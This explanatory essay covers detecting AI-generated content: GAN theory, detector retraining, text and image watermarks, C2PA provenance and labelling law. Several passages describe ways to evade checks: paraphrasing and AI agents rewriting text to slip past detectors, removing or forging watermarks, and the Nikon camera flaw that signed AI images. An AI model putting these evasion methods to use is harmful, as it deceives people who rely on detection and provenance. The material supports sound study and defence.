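Detector makers retrain their systems when new generators appear, and people who want fakes to pass as real look for ways around the retrained versions. The simplest mathematical model of this contest comes from *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014), which describes a method for building generators by training two neural networks against each other. One network produces images, and the other judges whether an image is real. The paper compares the generator to counterfeiters and the detector to the police.

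### The contest in theory

Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that a real item is *x*, and *q*(*x*) the probability that the generator produces *x*. The detector sees equal numbers of real and generated items and gives each a score *D*(*x*), its estimate of the chance that the item is real. Training pushes the detector to maximise

$$V = \sum_x \bigl[\,p(x)\log D(x) + q(x)\log(1-D(x))\,\bigr],$$

while the generator changes *q* to make the same quantity as small as possible.

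An ideal detector can choose its score for each item separately. The best score is where the derivative, *p*/*D* − *q*/(1 − *D*), equals zero, which gives

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}.$$

In the earlier restaurant review example, type D made up 10% of human reviews and 40% of generated ones, so the best score for it is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2. A detector that gives each type its best score ranks items in the same order as the likelihood ratio.

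Substituting the detector's best score into *V* gives −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far two distributions differ that is zero only when they are identical. The generator therefore does best by making *q* equal to *p*. The detector's score is then *p*/(*p* + *p*) = 1/2 for every item, so the detector does no better than chance.

Goodfellow and colleagues prove that training reaches this point if both networks have unlimited capacity, the detector is fully optimised after every change to the generator, and the generator's distribution can move directly towards the real one. In practice, networks have a limited number of parameters, and researchers train the two in alternating small steps. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey, notes that training can cycle, or collapse so that the generator produces only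 a few kinds of output.

Goodfellow's generator trains directly against the detector, whereas most developers outside the laboratory train their models to be useful and appealing, which often makes the output easier to detect. Others do try to avoid detection, including rewriting services and groups that adjust language models to get past the detector Pangram. Developers who train a model against a deception detector risk creating the same pressure to avoid detection. Detectors outside the laboratory also lose an advantage, because their makers do not receive a correctly labelled sample of every new fake.

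A generator has to match real content exactly to beat the ideal detector, but it only has to produce items that an existing detector misclassifies to beat that one. Those items may still be very different from real content, and retraining the detector can then restore detection.

### When a new generator appears

*Hitting a Moving Target* reports that the detector Pangram recognised only 34% of scientific abstracts written by GPT-5.4, though it was nearly perfect on older models. The problem lasted roughly two months, from GPT-5.4's release on 5 March 2026 until an update in May.

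Pangram had reported almost the opposite result soon after the release. Its detector flagged 1,135 of 1,141 samples (99.5%) that the company had generated for a variety of uses, without any training on GPT-5.4. Both results could be right, because a detector may catch a new model's ordinary writing but miss its abstracts. A company's launch-day test is therefore poor evidence of how well its detector handles specialised text. In *GPTZero detects GPT-5 even better in our August update*, Napier (2025) describes a smaller change for a rival detector, which caught 95% of GPT-5's text before training on it and over 97% afterwards.

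In *IncrementDET*, Du, Li and He (2026) tested detectors on twelve music generators introduced one at a time. They set each detector's threshold to flag about 5% of human music. A standard detector, fully retrained at every step, caught an average of 27% of tracks from the next generator before training on it, and 81% of tracks from all twelve after the last update. Their own system, which adds a small separate classifier for each generator, caught an average of 57% before training on the next generator and 97% after the last update.

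Adding classifiers raises the false-positive rate, just as running several detectors does. If twelve classifiers each flagged 5% of human tracks and their errors were independent, together they would flag 46% (1 − 0.95<sup>12</sup>). The measured figure was 34%, because some errors overlapped. To bring the total back to 5%, Du and colleagues had to lower each classifier's false-positive rate to 0.43%. Detection rates for most generators hardly changed, but the rate for Suno, a popular commercial one, fell from 99.5% to 82.5%. A detector that has to cover every generator ever released may therefore miss more fakes, even if it retains everything it learned about earlier generators.

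Detectors have more trouble with new generator designs than with new versions of old ones. In *AI-GenBench*, Pellegrini, Cozzolino and colleagues (2025) divided 36 image generators from 2017 to 2024 into nine groups by release date. They trained detectors on each group in turn and tested them on the next. The best detector had an average AUROC of 0.94 on generators it had not been trained on, but performance dropped sharply when Stable Diffusion arrived. Du and colleagues likewise found that a music generator was easiest to detect when the detector had been trained on one of similar design.

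Detectors can lose much of their accuracy if they aren't retrained. On images that circulated on X, one detector in *The Synthetic Media Shift* caught 75% of fakes from early 2023 but only 39% of those from late 2025. But time alone doesn't explain such losses. *Agent or Human?* (2026), a study of computer code written by AI agents, found that detection fell and later recovered even without retraining. *LLMTrace* (2025) found no sign that newer text generators were inherently harder to detect, after accounting for which models the detector's training data covered. For face and video fakes, *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) reports that a detector's confidence became less trustworthy on generators it handled badly, regardless of when they were released. Detectors don't seem to decay at a fixed rate, so retraining them on a regular schedule could still leave long gaps in detection.

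Sometimes a detector can adapt to new AI output just by moving its threshold. *SnapJudge* (Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra, 2026) tested the detector Pangram on mathematical proofs that leading AI models had written as typesetting code. Pangram's own labels caught 36% of them, but a new threshold, set to flag 0.1% of human passages, caught 88%, because Pangram's scores already separated most of the AI proofs from human ones. However, choosing that threshold required human proofs for comparison, and certified human writing is becoming harder to find.

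Detector makers can generate as much text as they need from a new model, but they can no longer assume that new writing on the web is human. *Hitting a Moving Target* simulated the effect of relying on older human text by training small detectors on scientific abstracts from 2010 and testing them on later ones. The false-positive rate for human sentences rose from 14% in 2010 to 27% in 2020. This problem did not appear to affect Pangram's estimates of recent AI use, perhaps because Pangram trains on far more text. Over several decades, though, detector makers could find it harder to keep up with changes in human writing than with new generators.

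### Who moves last

In 2023, Sadasivan and colleagues found that automatic rewriting defeated the detectors of that time. DetectGPT's AUROC fell from 0.965 to 0.252, far worse than guessing. Detector makers responded by training on rewritten text. *Paraphrasing Attack Resilience of Various AI-Generated Text Detection Methods* (2026) reports that RADAR, an early detector of this kind, improved accuracy by more than 31% over previous methods. In Jabarian and Imas's 2025 tests, the detector Pangram missed at most 5% of the passages altered by a commercial rewriting tool, but a year later it missed 10% of Epoch AI's imitations of particular authors. In September 2026, Dhingra and Pruthi reported in *Agents Can Use Base Models to Evade AI Detection* that an AI agent could produce text that leading detectors largely missed.

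Retraining a detector after each defeat may not be enough to keep it ahead. *Hitting a Moving Target* describes a three-round contest in which an AI agent altered machine-written abstracts to evade the latest detector, and the researchers then retrained the detector on the results. In the first round, Pangram, which the researchers could not retrain, caught 96% of ordinary AI abstracts but only 27% of the altered ones. In the last round, a conventional detector trained on all the earlier fakes still caught only 49% of the new ones. Retraining did make evasion harder, since the agent needed more attempts to beat the later detectors.

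A different kind of detector caught 99% of the AI text in the last round. It adapted to the unlabelled texts it was checking. This helps because texts from the same model and instructions tend to resemble one another, so a few hundred altered texts can reveal a pattern even when each one may look human. The detector's overall accuracy of 94.4% implies that it also flagged about 10% of human sentences. That error rate might be acceptable for estimating how much AI text a journal receives, but not for accusing an author.

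The experiment also let this detector adjust after the agent had finished, so the detector always moved last. Outside the laboratory, whether a later adjustment helps depends on how long a fake has to go undetected. A university can recheck a doctoral thesis years later with a better detector, so a cautious cheat has to worry about every future version. Later improvements don't help against a fake that only has to work briefly. *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma* (Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya, 2021) describes an imaginary school bully who is content if a fake video stays up for a few hours, and a market manipulator who needs to fool trading software for a fraction of a second.

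### Whether to publish a detector

Leibowicz and colleagues consulted ten people from news organisations, technology companies and human rights work about who should have access to detectors. They describe a dilemma in which giving more people access to a detector also makes it easier for others to learn to get past it.

| Access | Who can use it | What someone making fakes can learn | Outside audits |
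|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | Anyone | How it works in full | Easy |
| Unlimited public queries | Anyone | Whether any particular fake passes | Easy |
| Rate-limited service | Approved users | The results of a few tests, or more if an account leaks | Possible with permission |
| Secret | Its owner | Only what the owner's actions reveal | None |

If researchers publish a trained detector, a developer can train a generator directly against it. This comes closest to Goodfellow's contest between generator and discriminator. Researchers can instead publish the design and keep the trained parameters private, although well-funded groups, unlike most people, could still rebuild the detector.

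Limiting the number of queries helps strong detectors much more than weak ones. If each version of a fake has an independent chance *m* of passing, the chance that at least one of *k* versions passes is

$$1-(1-m)^k.$$

If a detector misses 0.1% of fakes, someone would need 1,000 attempts on average to get one past it, and a limit of 20 attempts would leave them a 2% chance of success. If it misses 10%, the same limit would leave them an 88% chance. These figures are rough because versions of the same fake tend to pass or fail together.

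Acting on a detector's result can reveal information about the detector, even if it is kept secret. A platform that removes a video immediately shows the uploader that it recognised the fake. Delaying the response reveals less but leaves the video up for longer. Leibowicz and colleagues suggest saving the best detectors for the most dangerous cases and sharing them among a few trusted organisations. Journalists and civil society groups would get weaker versions, with limited queries and training in how to use them.

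Restricting access to a detector makes sense when it is used to catch fake videos that could start a riot. It suits cheating cases much less well, because an accused student needs to be able to challenge the evidence. Secrecy also doesn't help a detector recognise unfamiliar kinds of fakes, and it makes such failures harder for outsiders to discover. Pangram let researchers query its detector, which allowed them to expose its trouble with GPT-5.4 and measure how badly it did against text designed to fool it.

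Secrecy may matter less now that general-purpose AI models are good detectors. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked 72 models whether people or machines had written various documents. On a sample of 860 documents, accuracy rose from 55% for GPT-4o, released in 2024, to 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. In a larger test, Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged at most one of 9,687 human documents. One of the researchers works for Pangram, which sells a detector and has no obvious interest in finding that its customers could use a general-purpose model instead.

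Anyone can now test a fake against a strong detector, regardless of what specialist companies publish. A private detector still has some value, because a fake that passes one detector may not pass another. The progress that improves generators has also improved detectors. But Desai and colleagues mostly tested ordinary AI text, and high accuracy on that is weak evidence that detectors can catch text designed to evade them.

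### What each round costs

| Task | Reported cost |
|---|---|
| Training a small text detector (*Hitting a Moving Target*) | About 20 minutes on one graphics processor |
| Training the largest image detector through all nine groups of generators (Pellegrini and colleagues) | 26 hours on one graphics processor |
| Adding a music generator by full retraining (Du and colleagues) | 14 to 26 minutes |
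| Adding a music generator with a separate classifier (Du and colleagues) | 9 to 14 seconds |
| Checking 1,000 documents with Pangram 4.1 (Desai and colleagues) | $376 |
| Checking 1,000 documents with GPT-6.1 Sol (Desai and colleagues) | $27 |
| Producing evasive text with an AI agent (Dhingra and Pruthi) | Up to 30 times an ordinary query |

*Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors* (2025) says that retraining on every past generator at each update takes a lot of computation. But a day of training on a single processor costs a company little, and it is much faster than replacing a banknote series, which takes central banks years. Commercial detectors are larger than these research systems, so they will cost more to train. Finding new fakes and labelling them correctly probably takes longer than retraining. Miyachi and Uys say that BitMind's scheme of paying outsiders for successful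 fakes spreads this cost among competing participants.

If one document in a hundred is AI-written, checking at the prices above costs $2.70 per AI-written document with GPT-6.1 Sol and about $38 with Pangram. Pangram's price is many times what Jabarian and Imas calculated in 2025 for passages of similar length, so detection does not always get cheaper.

Someone evading detection pays only for the fakes. If an ordinary query costs five cents, the evasive version costs up to $1.50, which is less than checking costs per AI document with either detector. A student with one essay would hardly notice the expense, but a spammer who needs a million messages would pay up to $1.5 million instead of $50,000.

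## Watermarks placed by the generator

A company that watermarks everything its generator produces can detect that text with simple arithmetic rather than a large classifier that needs regular retraining. The argument that detection fails as generated work becomes more like human work also mostly doesn't apply to watermarked text, because the company deliberately makes it different from human writing.

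### Counting favoured words

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described a scheme that depends on little more than counting. Before writing each token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score and converts the scores into probabilities. The watermark works as follows:

1. The generator combines the previous token with a secret key and uses the result to seed a random number generator.
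2. The random numbers divide the vocabulary into favoured tokens, which make up a share γ of it, and all the others.
3. The generator adds a fixed bonus δ to the scores of the favoured tokens, so it picks them more often.
4. It writes a token and repeats the process with a new division.

After "was", the division might favour "grey" over "overcast", and after "and" it might favour "overcast" over "grey", so no single word turns up suspiciously often. A checker with the key can recreate every division and count a text's favoured tokens without access to the generator.

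If a text has *T* tokens and *s* of them were favoured, the checker calculates

$$z = \frac{s-\gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}.$$

Here γ*T* is the number of favoured tokens expected from someone who doesn't know the key, and the denominator is the typical chance variation around that number. In a 200-word text with half the vocabulary favoured, a human writer should use about 100 favoured words, give or take seven. If the checker counts 130, the score is 30/√50, or 4.24. Fewer than one human text in 50,000 would score that high by chance.

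Kirchenbauer and colleagues flag a text when *z* exceeds 4, which should happen for about three in 100,000 human texts. This error rate is calculated from the random division of the vocabulary rather than from a sample of human writing, so it should depend little on who wrote the text. Students who naturally write like a chatbot, the group Garland worries about, have no special reason to use the favoured words.

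Repeated phrases are an exception. The checker scores a phrase the same way each time, so human writing that keeps using a phrase that happens to score high could be flagged unless the checker counts that phrase only once. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) also warns that the *z*-score is imprecise and produces more false positives in practice than it should in theory. A company still needs to test its threshold on human writing.

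### Length and choice

The score grows with the square root of the text's length. If 65% of the words are favoured, a 50-word text scores 2.12, a 200-word text scores 4.24 and an 800-word text scores 8.49.

It also depends on how much choice the generator has. Suppose only two next words are plausible, each has an even chance of being favoured, and the bonus δ is 2, which multiplies a favoured word's odds by about 7.4.

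| Probabilities of the two words before the bonus | Share of favoured words after the bonus | Words needed for an average score of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 69% | 110 |
| 90% and 10% | 61% | 340 |
| 99% and 1% | 52% | about 14,000 |

When one word is nearly certain, the watermark's bonus rarely changes which word the model picks. This protects the text from absurd errors, but it leaves almost nothing to detect in a list of capital cities or a well-known quotation.

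Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested the scheme on about 500 news-style texts of 200 tokens each, written by OPT-1.3B, a small language model. On average, about 160 of a text's 200 tokens were favoured. The checker caught 98.4% of the texts, including all 375 in which the model had the most choice. The texts it missed typically contained passages the model had memorised from human writing.

### SynthID-Text

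The bonus makes the generator choose some words more often than it otherwise would, which can lower quality. Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text can avoid this, at least on average. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) describes how the system picks each word through a tournament.

To choose each token, the generator first draws several candidates using its ordinary probabilities, so a likely token may be drawn more than once. A secret key and the four preceding tokens determine a score of 0 or 1 for each candidate. The candidates are paired at random, and the one with the higher score in each pair advances, with ties broken at random. This repeats with new scores each round until one token remains. Three rounds require eight candidates, and most of the paper's experiments used 30 rounds. To check a text, a detector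 recomputes all the scores and averages them.

If the two candidates in a round are different words, there is a three-quarters chance that at least one has a score of 1, and therefore that the winner does. Words chosen by human writers score 1 only half the time, because the writers choose without the key. The same is true of the generator's winners when one next word is so likely that both candidates are the same.

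Averaged over the random scores, this bias leaves each word's probability unchanged, because every word is as likely to get a 1 as any other. It does make answers to the same question somewhat less varied.

Google tested SynthID-Text on nearly 20 million live responses from its chatbot Gemini. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), Google gave some users watermarked answers and found no significant difference in how often people rated answers thumbs up or thumbs down. This is strong evidence that users didn't mind the watermark, but it doesn't show how well the watermark survives editing.

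### Invisible without the key

A watermark that readers never notice may still show up in a statistical analysis. Anyone who asks a generator to continue the same few words thousands of times might see that it chooses certain words more often than it would without the watermark. Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir published a scheme in 2023 that prevents this. According to *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023), the scheme guarantees that no feasible computation can distinguish marked from unmarked output without the key.

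The idea comes from cryptography. A generator normally uses a random number to choose each word. Cryptographers can use a key to compute numbers that appear random to any practical test, and a generator can use those numbers instead, as long as it doesn't reuse them. Anyone who could recognise the marked text without the key could also distinguish these numbers from truly random ones, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. Someone with the key can recompute the numbers and check whether the words match them.

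Because it uses a key, a watermark can also remain detectable after the differences that passive detectors rely on disappear. Suppose a generator's unmarked text has the same distribution as human writing, so passive detectors can only guess. If the generator adds one round of SynthID's tournament where it has a wide choice of words, about 150 of every 200 words will score 1, compared with about 100 in human writing, which gives a *z*-score of 7.1. The earlier limits based on total variation distance still apply, but the company has added a large distance that can be detected only with the key, and further improvement in the writing doesn't remove it.

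Advances in language models can still weaken a watermark by leaving fewer plausible words to choose from. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger models tend to be more certain of the next word and that training on human ratings can make output less varied. Such post-training may therefore make AI text easier for passive detectors to recognise but harder to watermark.

### Marks in images

An image has far more places to hide a signal than a text does. In a simple scheme, a key assigns a plus or a minus to each of a million pixels, and the generator makes the plus pixels one level brighter and the minus pixels one level darker, on a scale of 256. To check a picture, a detector adds up the brightness of the plus pixels and subtracts that of the minus pixels. The picture's own contents mostly cancel out, while the mark adds one level per pixel, or a million in total. If brightness typically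 varies by 50 levels, chance variation in the total is about 50,000, so the mark's contribution is 20 times larger.

Moving the picture by a single pixel would misalign the pattern, so practical systems need to be more robust. Zhang and colleagues describe two alternatives to marking finished images. A developer can train the generator to produce marked pictures, or alter the random process by which a diffusion model makes an image. According to *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026), Google designed SynthID's image watermark to remain detectable after cropping, compression, filtering or a screenshot.

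Rijo reports that Google had watermarked over 10 billion items by May 2025 and over 100 billion images and videos a year later. Constantin (2026) reports in *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* that the total had passed 180 billion, plus 240,000 years of audio, when Google opened its detector to the public in October 2026. These figures imply that Google was watermarking roughly 500 million images and videos a day. People ran just over a million checks a day with Google's tools, so they checked very little of what they saw.

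The detector also finds marks on output from OpenAI, Nvidia and the Korean company Kakao. It can't tell whether AI made a picture or only edited it. None of these figures measures how often the detector misses a marked picture after people have shared it, which matters more than the number of marks. Constantin also mentions a Reuters test in July in which Meta's separate checker missed cropped fakes made with Meta's own generator.

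### Marks in chatbot text

Text watermarking spread quickly in 2026, when companies began marking chatbot output to comply with EU law. Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text for its Claude models. By December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models that carry the watermark, though the watermark is unreliable in six older ones under some settings. In October, OpenAI introduced its own watermark, textGrain, which it said "matched or exceeded" methods such as SynthID, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Adding Text Watermarking In ChatGPT and Codex* (2026).

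OpenAI is unusual in giving detection rates for a commercial text watermark. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that OpenAI's checker detected the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages at a target false-positive rate of 1%. Changing a quarter of the words reduced the detection rate to 17%.

These results are much weaker than the 98.4% detection rate that Kirchenbauer and colleagues reported in 2023, even though their threshold was far stricter. Their test used a small model with a strong bonus, whereas OpenAI has to preserve the quality of a commercial product, and its newer models probably leave less choice between words. At OpenAI's detection and false-positive rates, if 1% of passages came from its marked models, only about 45% of flags would be correct.

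Passive detection may even work better than watermarking on short, unedited text. Pangram's error rates were no more than 0.5% on the Amazon reviews in Jabarian and Imas's study, which averaged 80 words, though the comparison with watermarking is rough because the texts were different. But a watermark doesn't depend on style, so it should still be present when a chatbot imitates a particular author well enough to fool Pangram.

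A watermark can still be detected after a good deal of editing if the text is long enough. If the scores follow a bell curve, OpenAI's figures imply that the edits removed a little over half of the average signal. An edited passage of about 1,070 tokens would then be as easy to detect as an unedited one of 200. This is encouraging for checking essays but doesn't help with short social media posts.

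Outsiders have trouble confirming that a company marks its text. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) applied a published watermark test to Claude without having the key. Ten initial attempts found no watermark in a model that Anthropic says it marks, although the test did detect one that he had added to an open model. A redesigned test, using about 5,000 responses, found a suspicious pattern in the marked Claude model but not in two models that Anthropic had not yet marked.

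Desyatirikov still called the result inconclusive, because Claude had refused some versions of the request more often than others. After Anthropic watermarked the other two models, one of them began to show a pattern of the same size, which makes a watermark the more likely explanation. But an open model without a watermark also produced a pattern that large. The only dependable check is Anthropic's own detector, which it offers to regulators, journalists, researchers, educational organisations and a few other groups.

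### Whether a watermark can be impossible to remove

Zhang and colleagues call a watermark strong if no attacker with limited computing power can remove it without noticeably lowering the quality of the output. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions. First, the attacker can judge whether one version of the output is at least as good as another. Second, the attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality and that, over many steps, can lead to a wide range of other good answers.

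In the proof, an attacker keeps making such changes and rejects any that lower the quality. After enough steps, the text is close to a random choice from all the good answers to the original request. A detector with a low false-positive rate can flag only a small share of those answers, because otherwise it would flag a lot of unmarked work. If it flags one good essay in a thousand, it has about a one in a thousand chance of flagging the final version. This works for any watermark, and the attacker doesn't need to know the key or which scheme the generator uses.

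The final text doesn't have to mean the same as the original. A student, for example, needs an essay that would earn the same grade, even if it makes different points. The argument is harder to apply to a faked statement or a picture of a particular event, because fewer alternatives would work.

Zhang and colleagues tried to remove three text watermarks from the output of Llama 2, an open language model. The average detection *z*-scores fell from 6.2 to 1.6, from 8.2 to 1.5 and from 3.5 to 0.7. The reduced scores were all below the detection threshold for a 5% false positive rate. GPT-4 rated the altered texts only slightly worse than the originals, but those ratings covered only the successful attempts. The approach also removed two image watermarks with little loss of quality.

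The assumption about judging quality is already realistic for ordinary writing. A chatbot can compare two essays fairly well, and judging an answer is usually easier than producing one. Zhang and colleagues expect judging to become easier as models improve, so progress in AI helps people remove watermarks, though it doesn't erase them by itself. It is also easy to make small changes that keep a text readable.

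The theorem's doubtful assumption is that small changes lead to enough different answers within a practical number of steps. *Sandcastles in the Storm* (2025), which re-examines the theorem, states the condition that for any prompt and any minimum level of quality, a series of acceptable changes must be able to connect any good answer to any other. This is a demanding condition, because an essay in favour of a policy and one against it may both be excellent while the versions halfway between them contradict themselves. But someone removing a watermark only needs to reach one good essay without the mark, so the attack could work even where the condition fails.

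*Sandcastles in the Storm* also calculates that a person who insists on output of at least median quality has only about half the maximum chance of success. This offers little protection when people can easily try again, though it would matter a great deal if each attempt took a lot of time or computing power.

Zhang and colleagues accept that weaker watermarks are still useful for keeping AI text out of training data and making cheating less convenient. Anthropic concedes that a complete rewrite will remove Claude's watermark but expects the watermark to survive light editing. A student who hands in a chatbot's answer unchanged could therefore still be caught, but someone running a well-funded influence campaign probably would not be, especially if they can use a generator that doesn't add watermarks.

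### Watermarks on human work

A watermark can also end up accidentally on work that a person wrote. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that a press office using Claude to tidy up or translate its own draft could give the document an AI signature. Anthropic says light proofreading leaves little or no mark because nearly all the words are still the author's. A translation, however, carries the full watermark because Claude chooses every word. The checker can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited.

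Someone could also watermark another person's work to discredit them. If they learned which words a scheme favours, they could write new text that the detector would identify as watermarked. Undetectable watermarks make this harder, and *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (Wang and Shang, 2025) treats protection against such forgery as one of the main reasons to want them. But a secret key can't stop someone from asking the real generator to rewrite a person's essay and then presenting the watermarked version as that person's original.

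Making a watermark hard to remove gives forgers another way to misuse it. If the mark survives edits, someone can change one sentence of a genuine chatbot answer into something offensive, and the result will still carry the company's watermark. A scheme that detected every alteration would solve the forgery problem, but anyone could then remove the mark by changing a word. *Let Watermarks Speak* (2024) proposes a scheme intended to resist both removal and forgery.

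Forgery matters most when a watermark supports an accusation. A false-positive rate of three in 100,000 covers only human text that matches the watermark by chance. Suppose 1% of a university's essays come from a watermarked generator and the checker is as accurate as the one Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested. If no honest essay had picked up a mark, 99.7% of the checker's flags would be correct. If one in a thousand had, through forgery or by accident, about 9% of the flags would fall on human work, and the *z*-score would not distinguish those essays from the generated ones.

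## Signed provenance and compulsory marking

A watermark can show that a generator produced a file, but it carries little other information. A provenance record is a cryptographically signed statement of a file's origin and edits, and it can accompany genuine photographs as well as AI-made ones. The main standard for these records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021.

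### From the camera to the viewer

Suppose a photographer takes a picture with a camera that supports C2PA, and a newspaper crops it before publication.

1. The camera calculates a hash of the picture, a short number that depends on all the image data. Changing one pixel gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make another picture with the same one.
2. The camera adds statements, called assertions, about such things as the time and the model of camera. It signs the hashes of the picture and the assertions with a private key.
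3. The newspaper's editing program makes a new record for the cropped picture. This lists the crop and includes the camera's record, and the program signs it with a key of its own.
4. A reader's software checks the newest signature, recalculates the hashes and then does the same for the earlier record.

If *x* is the cropped picture, *a*<sub>1</sub> to *a*<sub>n</sub> are the assertions, *r* is the camera's record and *k* is the editing program's private key, the signature is

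$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_k\bigl(H(x),\,H(a_1),\dots,H(a_n),\,H(r)\bigr),$$

where *H* is the hash. Anyone can check σ with the matching public key, but only someone with *k* can produce it. The public key comes in a certificate, and the reader's software must also decide whether to trust whoever issued that. C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the technical specification, calls the result tamper-evident. Anyone can still alter the picture, but its hash will then no longer match the signed one.

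Better generators don't weaken signed provenance, because a forger with a perfect picture still lacks the signing key. Publishing the checking software doesn't help forgers either, whereas a secret-key watermark becomes easier to forge or remove if its key leaks.

According to Creator Assertions' *Identity Assertion* (2024), a proposed extension to the standard, the signature comes from the maker of the camera or software. A valid signature is therefore evidence about the equipment. It doesn't make an assertion true, and the photographer's name appears only if somebody adds it.

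### Genuine signatures on false pictures

The Z6III was the first Nikon camera to support signing, through firmware released on 27 August 2025. A photographer named Adam Horshack found that the camera's multiple-exposure mode would sign a picture taken with a different camera that had no certificate. Nikon confirmed the fault on 4 September and suspended the service.

PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes how Horshack then went further. He generated a picture of a pug flying an aeroplane, converted it to Nikon's raw file format and used the same mode to get it signed. The result was an exact digital copy of an AI image with a valid camera signature. He didn't need to steal a key, because the camera signed the image with its own.

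Nikon revoked every certificate it had issued since the launch. It told even honest photographers that they could no longer use their signed pictures as evidence of provenance, and they can't retake news pictures to replace the lost proof. Time-stamps can protect older pictures if a key leaks on a known date, but this flaw seems to have been there from the start, so no earlier pictures were safe.

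Revocation also had less effect than it should have. Cameras that already held certificates could keep signing until their owners connected them to Nikon's service. PetaPixel reports that the available checking tools did not look for revoked certificates by default, though Horshack's pictures failed when he made a tool check for revocation. heise online's *Lessons learnt from the C2PA debacle* adds that other checking sites still accepted them. The C2PA specification includes a revocation check, so the fault was mostly in how people had set up the tools.

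A simpler trick that requires no flaw in the camera is to display an AI image on a good monitor and photograph it. The camera correctly records that it took a picture at that time. Sony's signing cameras also record depth information, which can reveal a flat surface. That should stop casual attempts, but a signature still can't establish that the scene in front of the lens was genuine.

Sometimes the main question is about the event a file shows rather than the file's origin. CBS News reports that after a Tomahawk cruise missile hit an Iranian elementary school in February 2026, killing more than 150 people, Iran released video as evidence that the missile was American. President Trump initially suggested that another country might have fired it. A camera signature could have helped show that the footage was authentic, but not who launched the missile.

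### Few cameras sign and few platforms show it

Most genuine photographs have no signature because most cameras cannot add one. Leica sold the first camera with C2PA signing in 2023, and Sony offers it on some professional models. Canon (2026) began introducing its system, aimed at news organisations, in May 2026 for two cameras, the EOS R1 and EOS R5 Mark II, starting in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Google's Pixel 10 phones, released in 2025, matter more for ordinary users because their standard camera app signs every photograph. But so few makes and models are covered that a missing signature alone is not a good reason to distrust a picture.

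OpenAI, Google, Adobe and Microsoft all attach C2PA records to AI-made images. Google has also persuaded other companies to work with its SynthID watermark. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) lists Apple and the voice company ElevenLabs among these partners.

Signed provenance records rarely reach viewers. A screenshot is a new file with no record, and social platforms often discard the record when they compress an upload. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded a video from OpenAI's generator Sora, with its C2PA record intact, to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was artificial, in a description they had to open.

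In a larger audit that autumn, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, put more than 500 AI-generated posts on several major platforms, which labelled about 30% of them. If half of all posts were AI-made and platforms labelled them at that rate, 41% of the unlabelled posts would still be AI-made. Both tests took place before the European marking rules applied, so the platforms may have improved since. But in the Reuters test of July 2026, Meta's checker missed cropped fakes from Meta's own generator.

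A watermark can carry an identifier that links to a stored copy of the lost record. But someone still has to check for the watermark, and only the platforms can do that for everything people see.

### Three sets of rules

| | European Union | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | AI Act, Article 50 | Labelling measures of 2025 | AI Transparency Act, as amended in 2025 |
| Start | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for marking by older systems | 1 September 2025 | 2 August 2026; later for platforms and cameras |
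| Who must mark | Providers of generators; professional users must label some content | Providers of generators; users must declare AI content they post | Providers with over a million monthly users |
| What counts | Images, audio, video and text | Images, audio, video, text and virtual scenes | Images, audio and video |
| Duty on platforms | None under the AI Act | Check for marks and label content | Keep and show provenance data from 2027 |
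| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Set by other laws | $5,000 per violation per day |

European rules require a company that provides a generator to put a hidden, machine-detectable mark in its output. A business that uses the generator must visibly label deepfakes, meaning realistic images, audio or video that people could take for authentic. The business must also label AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the substance and somebody holds editorial responsibility. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, an official set of answers, specifies that a spelling check doesn't count as this review.

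Shortly before the rules took effect, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave providers of generators already on the market four more months, until 2 December 2026, to add machine-readable marks. New generators and businesses that publish deepfakes still had to comply from 2 August.

The law exempts standard editing, but the boundary is sometimes awkward. According to the law firm Orrick's *Transparency Obligations for AI-Generated Content (Article 50)* (2026), correcting grammar or removing red-eye needs no mark, but translating a text or removing an object from a photograph needs one. So a tool that erased two parked vehicles from a picture of a fire hazard would have to mark the result. The Commission also excludes source code from the duty, even though AI now writes a lot of it.

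A voluntary code of practice dated 10 June 2026 (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026) turns these general duties into technical ones. Companies that sign it must add both signed metadata and an invisible watermark to images, audio and video. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, points out that the code doesn't mention C2PA, but that only C2PA meets its description of signed metadata.

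Signatories must also offer free detectors, though they may limit text detectors to verified experts such as journalists and researchers. Fact-checkers currently must try each company's tool in turn, which is slow and produces more false alarms than using a single tool. The code requires a shared system by 2 February 2027. One option is a public signpost in the content that identifies the right detector, which would avoid most of the extra false alarms.

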